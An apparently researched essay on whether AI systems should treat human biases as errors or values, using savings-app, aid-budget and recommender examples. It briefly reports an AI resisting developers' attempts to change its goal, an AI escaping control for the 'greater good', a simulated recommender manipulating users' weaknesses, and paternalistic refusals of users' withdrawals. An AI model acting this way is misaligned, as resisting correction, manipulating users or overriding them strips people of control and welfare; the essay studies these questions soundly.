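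Yudkowsky's example of thinking faster is someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see after another week's thought how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. This kind of thinking corrects mistakes about means. Someone who ignores a small daily risk would see how it adds up over forty years. Maria would notice that her $50 for one stranger doesn't fit with her $200 for 10,000, but thinking faster wouldn't settle whether she should multiply the $50 by 10,000 or divide the $200 by 10,000.

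Yudkowsky uses an imagined case to illustrate becoming more the people we wish we were. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real reason is hatred. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. This hope would grow stronger as he learned more, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

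The gym member who is sorry on Thursday evening and still sorry on Saturday is in a similar position. The sleeper may not be, because they may wish to be more disciplined at ten in the evening and less driven at six in the morning. Arbital also lists better self-control as an improvement, but notes that this raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others.

Growing up further together means the AI should also predict how people would influence each other, instead of imagining each person deciding alone. That influence might raise Maria's $200, since her friends probably admire generosity. But we would still have to decide whether she had grown morally or had given in to social pressure.

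Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. It has *spread* if it could come out in several ways, *muddle* if the person's wishes contradict each other, and *distance* if the result would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. Correcting the neglect of a daily risk involves little of the three, because most people would agree with the correction once they saw the risk added up. Maria's case has a lot of spread. The sleeper who resents both being woken by the alarm and being left to sleep is an example of muddle.

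### Can one adviser judge every life?

To compare the lives open to you, an adviser would have to know what each one is like. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable, partly because of this requirement. Suppose you are choosing between a life of careful saving and a life lived mostly for the moment. Part of the pleasure of living for the moment is hardly thinking about the future. An adviser who remembers forty years of careful saving may be unable to experience it that way. We could wipe the adviser's memory between the two lives, but then the adviser would have trouble comparing them.

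Sobel also worried that an adviser who had experienced perfection might think that an ordinary person would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati raised a related problem. Her premise is that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about, as Norlin (1995) reports in *Review of "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good"*. If you had fully taken in every life you could lead, you might care about very different things, and it isn't obvious why the wishes of that version of you should have authority over your own.

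Yudkowsky replied to Sobel in the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to count the strength of that craving as a reason to give him some. He would therefore prefer an adviser who predicts what each life would be like and judges it by the values he has now. He thinks the worry about being better off dead arises because people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their own situation, and feel losses at least twice as strongly as gains. This habit already makes people's choices inconsistent, so he would remove it before asking for the advice.

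These answers seem right about heroin, but they depend on excluding the craving and the extra weight on losses from the adviser beforehand. If we also exclude the pull of a warm bed, the adviser will side with the evening self. People also come to love things they now have no taste for, such as opera, and judging every future by present values could leave these out.

The AI could instead model several advisers, each a version of the person who had developed along a different path, and let them vote and trade with one another, as in a parliament. One reader asked why we should trust a parliament to settle conflicts of value within a person if we doubt that one can settle them between people.

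### Why idealise at all?

In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch raised a more basic question: if our attitudes make things valuable, why should improved attitudes count for more than the ones we have?

Reading a working watch in good light makes sense because there is a fact about what time it is and these conditions help you find it. But suppose helping strangers is valuable to Maria only because she cares about them. Then there is no further fact for better conditions to reveal, and her present concern should do just as well as the concern she would have under those conditions. In a later paper, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch observes that philosophers with this kind of view rarely let all of our actual responses count.

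Sobel defended the use of informed desires against Enoch, despite his own doubts about fully informed advisers. He argued, roughly, that we want things for what they are, and that a desire based on a false picture of a thing isn't really a desire for that thing. On this view, Fred wanted the diamond even though he asked for box A.

This is a good reason to correct false beliefs, but it gives us no reason to remove present bias from Augenblick's subjects, who already knew what the work was like.

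Another reply to Enoch compares value with colour. Perhaps a tomato is red only because of how it looks to us in daylight, even if it looks different under a blue lamp. So there is nothing odd about a property that depends on our responses under particular conditions. But people disagree about whether to judge the alarm by what someone wants in the evening or in the morning, whereas everyone accepts daylight as the standard for a tomato's colour.

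### Reflection can end in different places

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who is drawn to idealisation, worries that its result may depend on how it is done. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. If you are an altruist and know that the novel would convert you too, should your ideal self read it? You would call it brainwashing now, but after reading it you would say that it had helped you see the truth.

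Much the same could happen to Maria with more ordinary reading. If she reads the argument for multiplying first, she might give more, make friends at the charity and come to care deeply about its work. If she reads the argument for dividing first, she might lose interest in news about strangers, as Wei Dai did. Either way, she could later read the other argument and be unmoved by it, even if it would have persuaded her had she read it first.

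Some evidence suggests that careful thought doesn't remove this kind of dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* cites a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of questions influenced professional philosophers' moral judgments. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect.

Carlsmith thinks we can tolerate a good deal of disagreement among our possible ideal selves. Hardly any of his would want to spend their resources on eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. When they disagree, he thinks he has to choose which of them to listen to, if any. Even if they all agreed, he could still reject what they had become.

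### The circularity problem

Removing people's errors requires knowing which of their patterns are errors. In the first version of the alarm example, the sleeper values the morning's work more than the extra hour in bed, but discounts hyperbolically. Suppose an AI imagines the sleeper with every relevant fact and unlimited time to think, and asks this improved sleeper at six whether to get up.

- If the AI leaves the discounting in place, the improved sleeper stays in bed.
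- If the AI removes the discounting, the improved sleeper gets up.

The answer depends entirely on whether the AI removed the discounting. To decide whether to remove it, the AI must already have determined whether it is an error, which is the question it started with.

Perhaps the AI could ask people how they want to be improved. Yudkowsky's proposal includes this, and he saw that it could be circular, because you can't work out which definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser without already having one. His solution is to start with the person as they are. The AI gives them more knowledge and time to think, then asks what they now mean by wisdom. It makes them wiser by that definition and asks again, until the answer stops changing.

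The answer people settle on may depend on when the AI first asks. Suppose the sleeper has β = 0.5, so that anything not immediate gets half weight. If the AI first asks at ten in the evening, the sleeper tells it to halve the gap between their β and 1, and each improved self asks for the same again. Their β rises to 0.75, then 0.875, and continues towards 1. If the AI first asks at six in the morning, the sleeper says they are fine as they are, and β stays at 0.5. In both cases, the person at the end is happy with the process.

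That happiness is weak evidence that the process was good. Carlsmith points out that if someone brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips, you could easily end up approving of the brainwashing.

Arbital has a more modest suggestion for someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could predict what this person would ask for if they knew their preferences were circular. If the answer varied wildly with how the AI explained the problem, the AI could fall back on something simpler, such as the topping they would pick from all three, or let them choose for themselves. This gives the AI a way to detect that reflection hasn't settled the matter, though it doesn't reveal which preference was the mistake.

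### Does reflective equilibrium escape the circle?

The political philosopher John Rawls described a method that doesn't require a picture of the ideal person. You start with your moral judgments, look for principles that account for them, and revise both until they agree, a state called *reflective equilibrium*. In the *wide* version, which Rawls preferred, you also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from subjects such as psychology. You can revise any of your judgments.

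Rawls would first set aside judgments that people make when they are upset, hesitant or likely to gain from the answer. This makes the argument circular again. The sleeper at six is half awake and stands to gain an hour in bed, so Rawls's filter would exclude the morning self before reflection began. Joseph Raz argued that a hesitant judgment may well be rejected later, but that this is no reason to leave it out at the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the method also refuse to exclude judgments in advance for being unjustified, since the process should determine which ones are.

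Without the filter, reflective equilibrium avoids assuming which patterns are errors. Maria can start with both her $50 and her $200. She can then consider the principles that every life counts equally and that she needn't ruin herself for strangers, along with the finding that people support saving 98% of 150 lives more strongly than saving all 150. She then gives up whatever she finds least convincing.

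The drawback is that she may be able to reach several equilibria. Rawls accepted that this could happen to one person, and that the equilibrium they reached might depend on the judgments they started with or the course of their reflection.

Some critics think the method is nearly empty, because its defenders can accommodate any objection by adding it to the things people should reflect on. Scanlon largely agrees, but answers that the method forbids deciding in advance that one class of judgments is justified or that another doesn't count. In this case, that rules out setting β to 1 before the person has considered the matter. An AI would have to talk the matter through with Maria or predict how such a conversation would go, and there may be several ways it could go.

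### When people differ in patience

Yudkowsky called his proposal *coherent* extrapolated volition because the AI would act for all of humanity, and mainly where people's improved wishes agreed. The strength and clarity of a wish would count as well as the number of people who held it, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want the AI to protect them from destruction, but they might not agree on pizza toppings, so it should protect them and leave the toppings alone.

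It is harder to let each person decide how patient to be, because people who share a budget or a climate have to make some decisions about the future together. These decisions cause problems even if reflection has removed everyone's present bias.

Suppose Rosa and Karl both discount exponentially. Each year of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9 for Rosa and by 0.5 for Karl. They make joint decisions by averaging their weights:

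| Delay | Rosa | Karl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One year | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Two years | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

Suppose Rosa and Karl, deciding together, can have 10 now or 14 next year. The 14 is worth 14 × 0.70 = 9.8 to them now, so they take the 10. If they can instead have 10 in one year or 14 in two, the options are worth 10 × 0.70 = 7.0 and 14 × 0.53 = 7.42, so they plan to wait for the 14. After a year, this choice is identical to the first, and they take the 10. Their joint decision has changed even though neither of them has changed their mind, since Rosa always preferred to wait and Karl always preferred the 10.

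The economists Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that adding up people's preferences in this way always produces present bias if their discount factors differ. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight at a delay of t is

∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + t)

This is the hyperbolic formula with k = 1, even though everyone in the group discounts exponentially. Jackson and Yariv also prove that any rule, not just averaging, will be time-inconsistent if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't simply follow one member.

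In a laboratory experiment, people chose streams of payments for others who differed from one another in patience. About three quarters of these planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. An AI that watched them could easily conclude that they lacked self-control, when many were probably trying to be fair.

Millner and Heal point out that the proof assumes the group treats every year alike. Rosa and Karl can keep to their plans if each year they multiply each person's influence by that person's discount factor. After one year, Rosa's influence is 0.9 and Karl's is 0.5. The average weight on a reward a year away is then (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5)/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.76. The 14 is worth 10.6, so they wait as planned. But Karl's share of the influence shrinks quickly, to about 0.3% after ten years.

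Millner and Heal defend this with a story about twins who share an inheritance equally. Ada is impatient and spends her half quickly, while Bertha saves. A planner who gave the twins equal influence again ten years later would want to give Ada some of Bertha's savings, which seems unfair to Bertha. The story supports letting Karl's influence fall if he has already had more of what he wanted, but it is less convincing if he hasn't.

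### What this requires of an AI's reward function

Jackson and Yariv suggest that a person may be like a group, made up of motives that give different weight to the future. Present bias could then arise even if none of these motives is an error, and the person might keep it on reflection as a fair compromise between them.

The compromise can still turn out badly. The computer scientist Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent with two motives, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and the play motive has a daily discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, and the work motive has a factor of 0.9. Adding the two motives together gives

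play every day: 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00

work every day: 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00

play today, then work every day: 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20

The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day the calculation is the same, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the three plans.

In reinforcement learning, the reward normally depends only on the agent's current situation and action. Pitis proves that such a reward function cannot, in general, combine motives or people with different discount factors while meeting several reasonable conditions. The main conditions are that the agent is time-consistent, maximises expected utility, is indifferent between two options whenever they serve every motive equally well, and gives each motive some influence.

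The combined reward must therefore also depend on the past. The AI can manage this with one extra number for each motive, which it updates as Rosa and Karl updated their influence. After a day of play, the play motive has a weight of 0.5 and the work motive has 0.9. Then

play again, then work: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68

start work now: 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70

So the agent starts work. A household assistant serving both Rosa and Karl would need a similar memory. Without it, the assistant would have to give up one of Pitis's conditions, for example by putting off the same job every day or by following only Rosa or only Karl.

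Keeping this memory for ever has the same drawback as fixing the weights to the calendar, because the preferences people had on the first day determine everything that follows. Pitis proposes letting the old weights fade. In one example, the agent slowly comes to value an occasional day off. If the old weights never fade, it plays once and then works for ever. If it keeps 90% of the old weights at each step and takes the rest from its current preferences, it plays once, works for 14 days, and then plays every tenth day. Judged by its first-day preferences, this schedule is worth 3.105, compared with a maximum of 3.200. This seems a good compromise, although how fast the old weights should fade is another question about values.

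Pitis notes that the impossibility would disappear if there were one objectively correct discount rate. It would also disappear if reflection led Rosa and Karl to the same rate. Caplan would expect both of them to give up discounting for time itself. But even if they knew all the facts and calculated correctly, they could still care about the future to different degrees.

### Which patterns would survive?

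Reflection is easiest to trust when people would reach the same answer almost however they reflected. It would probably correct false beliefs about rare losses, the failure to add up a daily risk, and the calculation errors behind much of the discounting curve over months and years. Few people would insist on keeping these errors once they understood them. The same is true of scope insensitivity when the donor wanted to help as many as possible but didn't notice the number.

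People may well keep some other patterns. A donor can think carefully and still want to give a fair share. Someone who refuses to pay Pascal's mugger may still refuse after hearing all the arguments. Tom, who halves the weight of a reward for each day of delay, might give up some of his impatience if he imagined next week's toothache vividly enough, but he might not give up all of it.

In some cases, reflection may not give an answer. Maria could reach a stable view by caring more about the 10,000 strangers or by caring less about the one. If the sleeper regrets the extra hour every afternoon, most ways of reflecting would probably lead them to favor getting up. But if they want to get up the next day when they think about it in the evening, want to stay in bed when morning comes, and don't care at any other time, there may be no further preference for an AI to discover.

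## What should an AI do while the question is open?

Even when reflection gives no answer, an assistant has to do something when the next payday comes. It could follow any of four policies:

- *Reproduce* the pattern: do what the person has usually done.
- *Correct* it: do what the person would do without the supposed error.
- *Serve the advance choice*: do what the person chose beforehand, when calm.
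- *Leave the decision*: stay uncertain, tell the person what is at stake, and do what they then decide.

### A savings account that keeps emptying

Suppose Nadia now lets her savings app move £100 into a separate account every payday, but always asks for it back a few days later.

An app that reproduces the pattern pays her, and after a few months it stops moving the money at all. An app that corrects the pattern refuses because it treats her withdrawals as present bias. An app that follows her advance choice also refuses if she told it to on a quiet Sunday. If she instead decided that Sunday to spend the money on a holiday, it pays without objection, whereas the correcting app might still refuse. An app that leaves the decision with her reminds her of her plan, asks if she still wants the money, and pays if she says yes.

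Following the choice Nadia made in advance is attractive because the plan is her own. But Rizzo and Whitman's objection to siding with the earlier self still applies. It would help to know whether she was glad a month later that the app had refused.

Whether the app should pay or refuse depends on how likely it is that her withdrawals reflect a value, and on how bad each mistake would be. Here are some invented payoffs for one withdrawal:

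| | Withdrawing reflects a value | Withdrawing is an error |
|---|---|---|
| App pays | 0 | −4 |
| App refuses | −12 | 0 |
| App asks, and Nadia answers correctly | −1 | −1 |

A mistaken refusal is the worst result because Nadia may need the money for rent. Let p be the probability that withdrawing reflects a value. Her expected loss is 4(1 − p) if the app pays and 12p if it refuses, so refusing is better only if p is below 1/4. The app should therefore be more than 75% sure that she is making a mistake before it overrules her.

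Asking carries a penalty of 1 for the delay and annoyance. Asking is better than paying if p is below 3/4, and better than refusing if p is above 1/12. If the app can ask, it should therefore refuse outright only when it is about 92% sure she is making a mistake.

But Nadia may answer wrongly. Suppose that when withdrawing is an error, she realises this only half the times the app asks, and otherwise takes the money. Asking then costs 1 if withdrawing reflects a value and 1 + 4/2 = 3 if it is an error. Asking is now the best option only if p is between about 0.21 and 0.5. If she never realised her mistake, asking would only delay the payment.

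The app could also ask her once about the whole year. If her answer is reliable for all twelve paydays, the loss from asking is still 1, while the loss from paying by mistake is 48 and the loss from refusing by mistake is 144. Asking is then best if p is between about 0.01 and 0.98.

The developer can't determine p from the record of withdrawals and has to start with an assumption, perhaps that people who complain about a habit for months usually mean it. Under that assumption, her complaints would lower p.

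### Two emergencies and one budget

Suppose an AI system divides an aid agency's £10 million between a flood that threatens 5,000 people and a famine that threatens a million. Saving a person costs £2,000 in the flood and £1,000 in the famine. The money could save everyone in the flood, or 10,000 people in the famine, only 1% of those in danger there. In the past, officials have split the budget equally between emergencies, regardless of their size.

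If the system reproduces this pattern, it gives each emergency £5 million and saves 2,500 + 5,000 = 7,500 people. If it corrects the pattern by counting every life equally, it gives the famine everything and saves 10,000. (Counting lives equally doesn't always favour the larger emergency. If the two prices were the other way round, the system would fund the flood first.)

Suppose the agency's board decided last year that every emergency should get at least a fifth of the budget. The flood then gets £2 million and the famine £8 million, which saves 1,000 + 8,000 = 9,000 people. This advance choice seems to have more authority than Nadia's. When Nadia chooses on Sunday, she doesn't feel the temptation she will have to resist on Friday. The board members won't have to resist any personal temptation, and deciding early mainly means deciding before they have seen photographs of the victims. They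 may well think they decide better that way.

If the system left the decision to the board, it would show the board all three divisions and the number of people each would save. In some experiments, people are more sensitive to numbers when they see options side by side. But the people in danger have no say, and some may die while the board deliberates. Every division gives the famine at least £5 million, so the system can reduce this harm by sending that much immediately and asking the board only about the rest.

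Suppose 150 people die because of the delay in spending the rest. If the board chooses to give everything to the famine, that saves 2,500 more people than the officials' equal split, or 2,350 after subtracting the deaths from the delay. Asking therefore saves lives on average if there is more than a 6% chance (150/2,500) that the board will choose this.

### Profiting from people's mistakes

An AI that treats errors as values can make them permanent. The officials who split budgets equally might change their minds or retire, but a system trained on their decisions could keep splitting budgets equally at every agency that used it.

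A system can also gain from people's errors. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a service that recommends one video a day from 1,000 and earns a reward whenever the user watches to the end. Five numbers describe features of each video that relate to people's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and another five describe features that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Each user has ten corresponding numbers for their tastes and weaknesses.

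Let r be the squared distance between a video and the user's tastes, and s the squared distance between the video and the user's weaknesses. Then

chance that the user watches to the end = e^(−r − s)

value of the video to the user = 10 − 100r

Doing something else is worth 0 to the user. Suppose one video has r = 0.05 and s = 0.75. It is worth 5 to the user, who has a 45% chance of finishing it. Another video has r = 0.13 and s = 0.13. It is worth −3, but the service recommends it because the user has a 77% chance of finishing it.

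Across 150 simulated users, a service that had information about both their tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish an average of about 77% of its videos, but its average value to them was about −2.4. A service that always picked the video the user would like best got them to finish only about 46%, but its average value to them was about +3. Services that started with less information moved towards the first result as they learned. One that started with information only about users' tastes did the least harm at first, then did more as it learned their weaknesses.

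Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI that knows people's irrationalities is more dangerous than one that knows their values, and that developers should teach it values directly instead of having it learn biases and infer values from them. This conflicts with the approach of researchers who give an AI a model of human biases so that it can infer what people want.

Their simulation gives only limited support for this advice. The service that did users the most good could have known all about their weaknesses and still made the same recommendations, because it wasn't trying to keep them watching. The other services did harm because of what they aimed at. But developers can't be sure during training that an AI has the right aim, which gives them some reason to limit what it knows about people's weaknesses until training ends.

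The simulation also assumes an answer to this report's question, because it labels five features as preferences and five as irrationalities. Some viewers enjoy cliffhangers, and a service that avoided cliffhangers would make the opposite mistake by treating those viewers' preference as an irrationality.

### Overruling people who were right

An AI that treats a person's value as an error is being paternalistic and may be wrong, but there is a good case for some paternalism. Nadia's app needs a default, and she will probably save more if the money stays in the account unless she asks for it. Shops and lenders also have reasons to exploit her impatience, so an app that always defers to her may leave her open to whichever of them pressures her most. If she regrets nearly every withdrawal, she might later be grateful for a refusal, just as most people would want a friend to take their car keys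 after they had been drinking.

But the friend can see that the driver is drunk, may be preventing a death, and will return the keys in the morning. The app has only a record of payments. Nadia may be helping her sister with the rent, or moving money out of an account that a controlling partner can see. She would have to explain this to the app to get her own money.

If the app never lets Nadia withdraw, it also won't learn what she would have done with the money or whether she would have regretted it, so it may never discover any mistake it made about her.

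On most liberal views, the case against correction seems stronger when adults are spending their own money. The table supports the same conclusion without relying on politics, because a mistaken refusal can do much more damage than a mistaken payment. The app can still correct Nadia's beliefs. If she thinks she has been saving about £50 a month, the app should show her that she has saved nothing since March, and then let her decide.

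The argument against overruling the officials has to be different for the aid budget. The board has the authority to spend the money and answers to donors for it, while the system doesn't. Paternalism isn't really the objection, because the system would be overruling the officials for the sake of people in the flood and the famine. The board's authority is a reason to persuade it rather than overrule it, but doesn't justify hiding the 2,500 deaths or presenting an equal split as just a matter of taste.

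### What developers tell their assistants

AI companies have begun to publish rules for cases like Nadia's. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave. Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, but also respect their right to make decisions about their own life. If Claude disagrees with what a user wants, it can voice its concerns and should then normally do as they ask. It should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants.

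This is mostly the policy of leaving the decision with the person, though Askell and colleagues also use a form of idealisation, since they want Claude to allow only the kinds of reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn to write it. But if they have said they want to get better at programming, Claude should take that into account, which is closer to serving a choice the person made in advance.

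The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives similar instructions. The assistant may politely push back when a request seems to be against the user's interests, but it should respect their final decision. It should consider their long-term goals but not pursue them on its own initiative. For longer tasks, it agrees with the user on what it may do and must not go beyond this, even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. That rules out correcting Nadia against her will. OpenAI also wants to avoid constant requests for confirmation, because users may start approving everything out of habit. This is another reason for the app to ask about the whole year.

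The rules are less helpful to someone who wants to commit themselves in advance. When two instructions from a user conflict, the assistant normally follows the later one, so Nadia's request on Friday would cancel what she said on Sunday. But a developer's instructions outrank a user's. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has told a maths tutor to give only hints, and it keeps to hints even when a student demands the full solution. Nadia could commit herself by choosing an app whose developer has told the assistant to wait two days before any withdrawal.

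OpenAI also tells the assistant to assume, unless evidence suggests otherwise, that users have a weak preference for things like kindness, truth and self-actualization. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but it is mild and users can override it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends following instructions even when some people would disagree with the result. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it thought were good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a great many people. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. This matters because a system can please people in the moment without helping them, as the flattering version of ChatGPT did.

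Adults and children may need different policies. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that they have different developmental needs from adults.

### Can anyone undo the mistake?

Suppose the app is 80% sure that Nadia's withdrawals are errors, and can't ask her. With the payoffs in the table, refusing loses her 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 on average and paying loses her 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so the app should refuse.

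Now suppose the app has to adopt a rule for her next 100 withdrawals. If she can get the rule changed after one mistaken refusal, she still loses only 2.4 on average when the app refuses. If nobody can change the rule, she loses 240. In that case, if the app could find out what she wants by the following payday, it would do much better to pay this time, which loses her 3.2, and decide on the rule later. The more permanent a decision is, the larger the loss it is worth accepting to learn more before making it.

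In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an assistant to delete old promotional emails, and it offers to archive them instead so that the user can recover them. Nadia's app could likewise put her money in an account with a two-day withdrawal delay instead of locking it away for five years.

When an AI advises many people, its mistakes are larger and harder to correct. Human financial advisers disagree, so a bad theory about saving harms only some of their clients. If one app applies the same theory to a million users, it may be wrong about a large share of them at once. Its developer could first offer the two-day delay to a thousand volunteers and ask them a year later whether they were glad of it.

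A mistake in the goals of a powerful AI could be much worse. Suppose developers give a system the goal of maximising the expected number of lives saved, so that it avoids the officials' insensitivity to numbers. It will divide the aid budget better, but it may also give in to Pascal's mugger. The developers can try to change the goal if they notice in time, but Gorman and Armstrong warn that a powerful AI might try to stop them. The AI would expect to save fewer lives if it had a different goal. The same problem arises if developers build in the officials' insensitivity instead.

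Askell and colleagues want Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, because training is imperfect and any version of Claude could have mistaken views or harmful values. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution*, some people still think OpenAI's approach is safer. They worry that an AI with long-term goals could more easily conclude that it should escape human control for the greater good than one that only follows the day's instructions. But an AI that only follows instructions will also act on its users' errors, unless it points them out and the users change their minds.

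Waiting can do permanent harm too, so keeping a decision open isn't always the cautious choice. Nadia can start saving again next month, but people may die in the famine while the agency's board is still discussing the budget.
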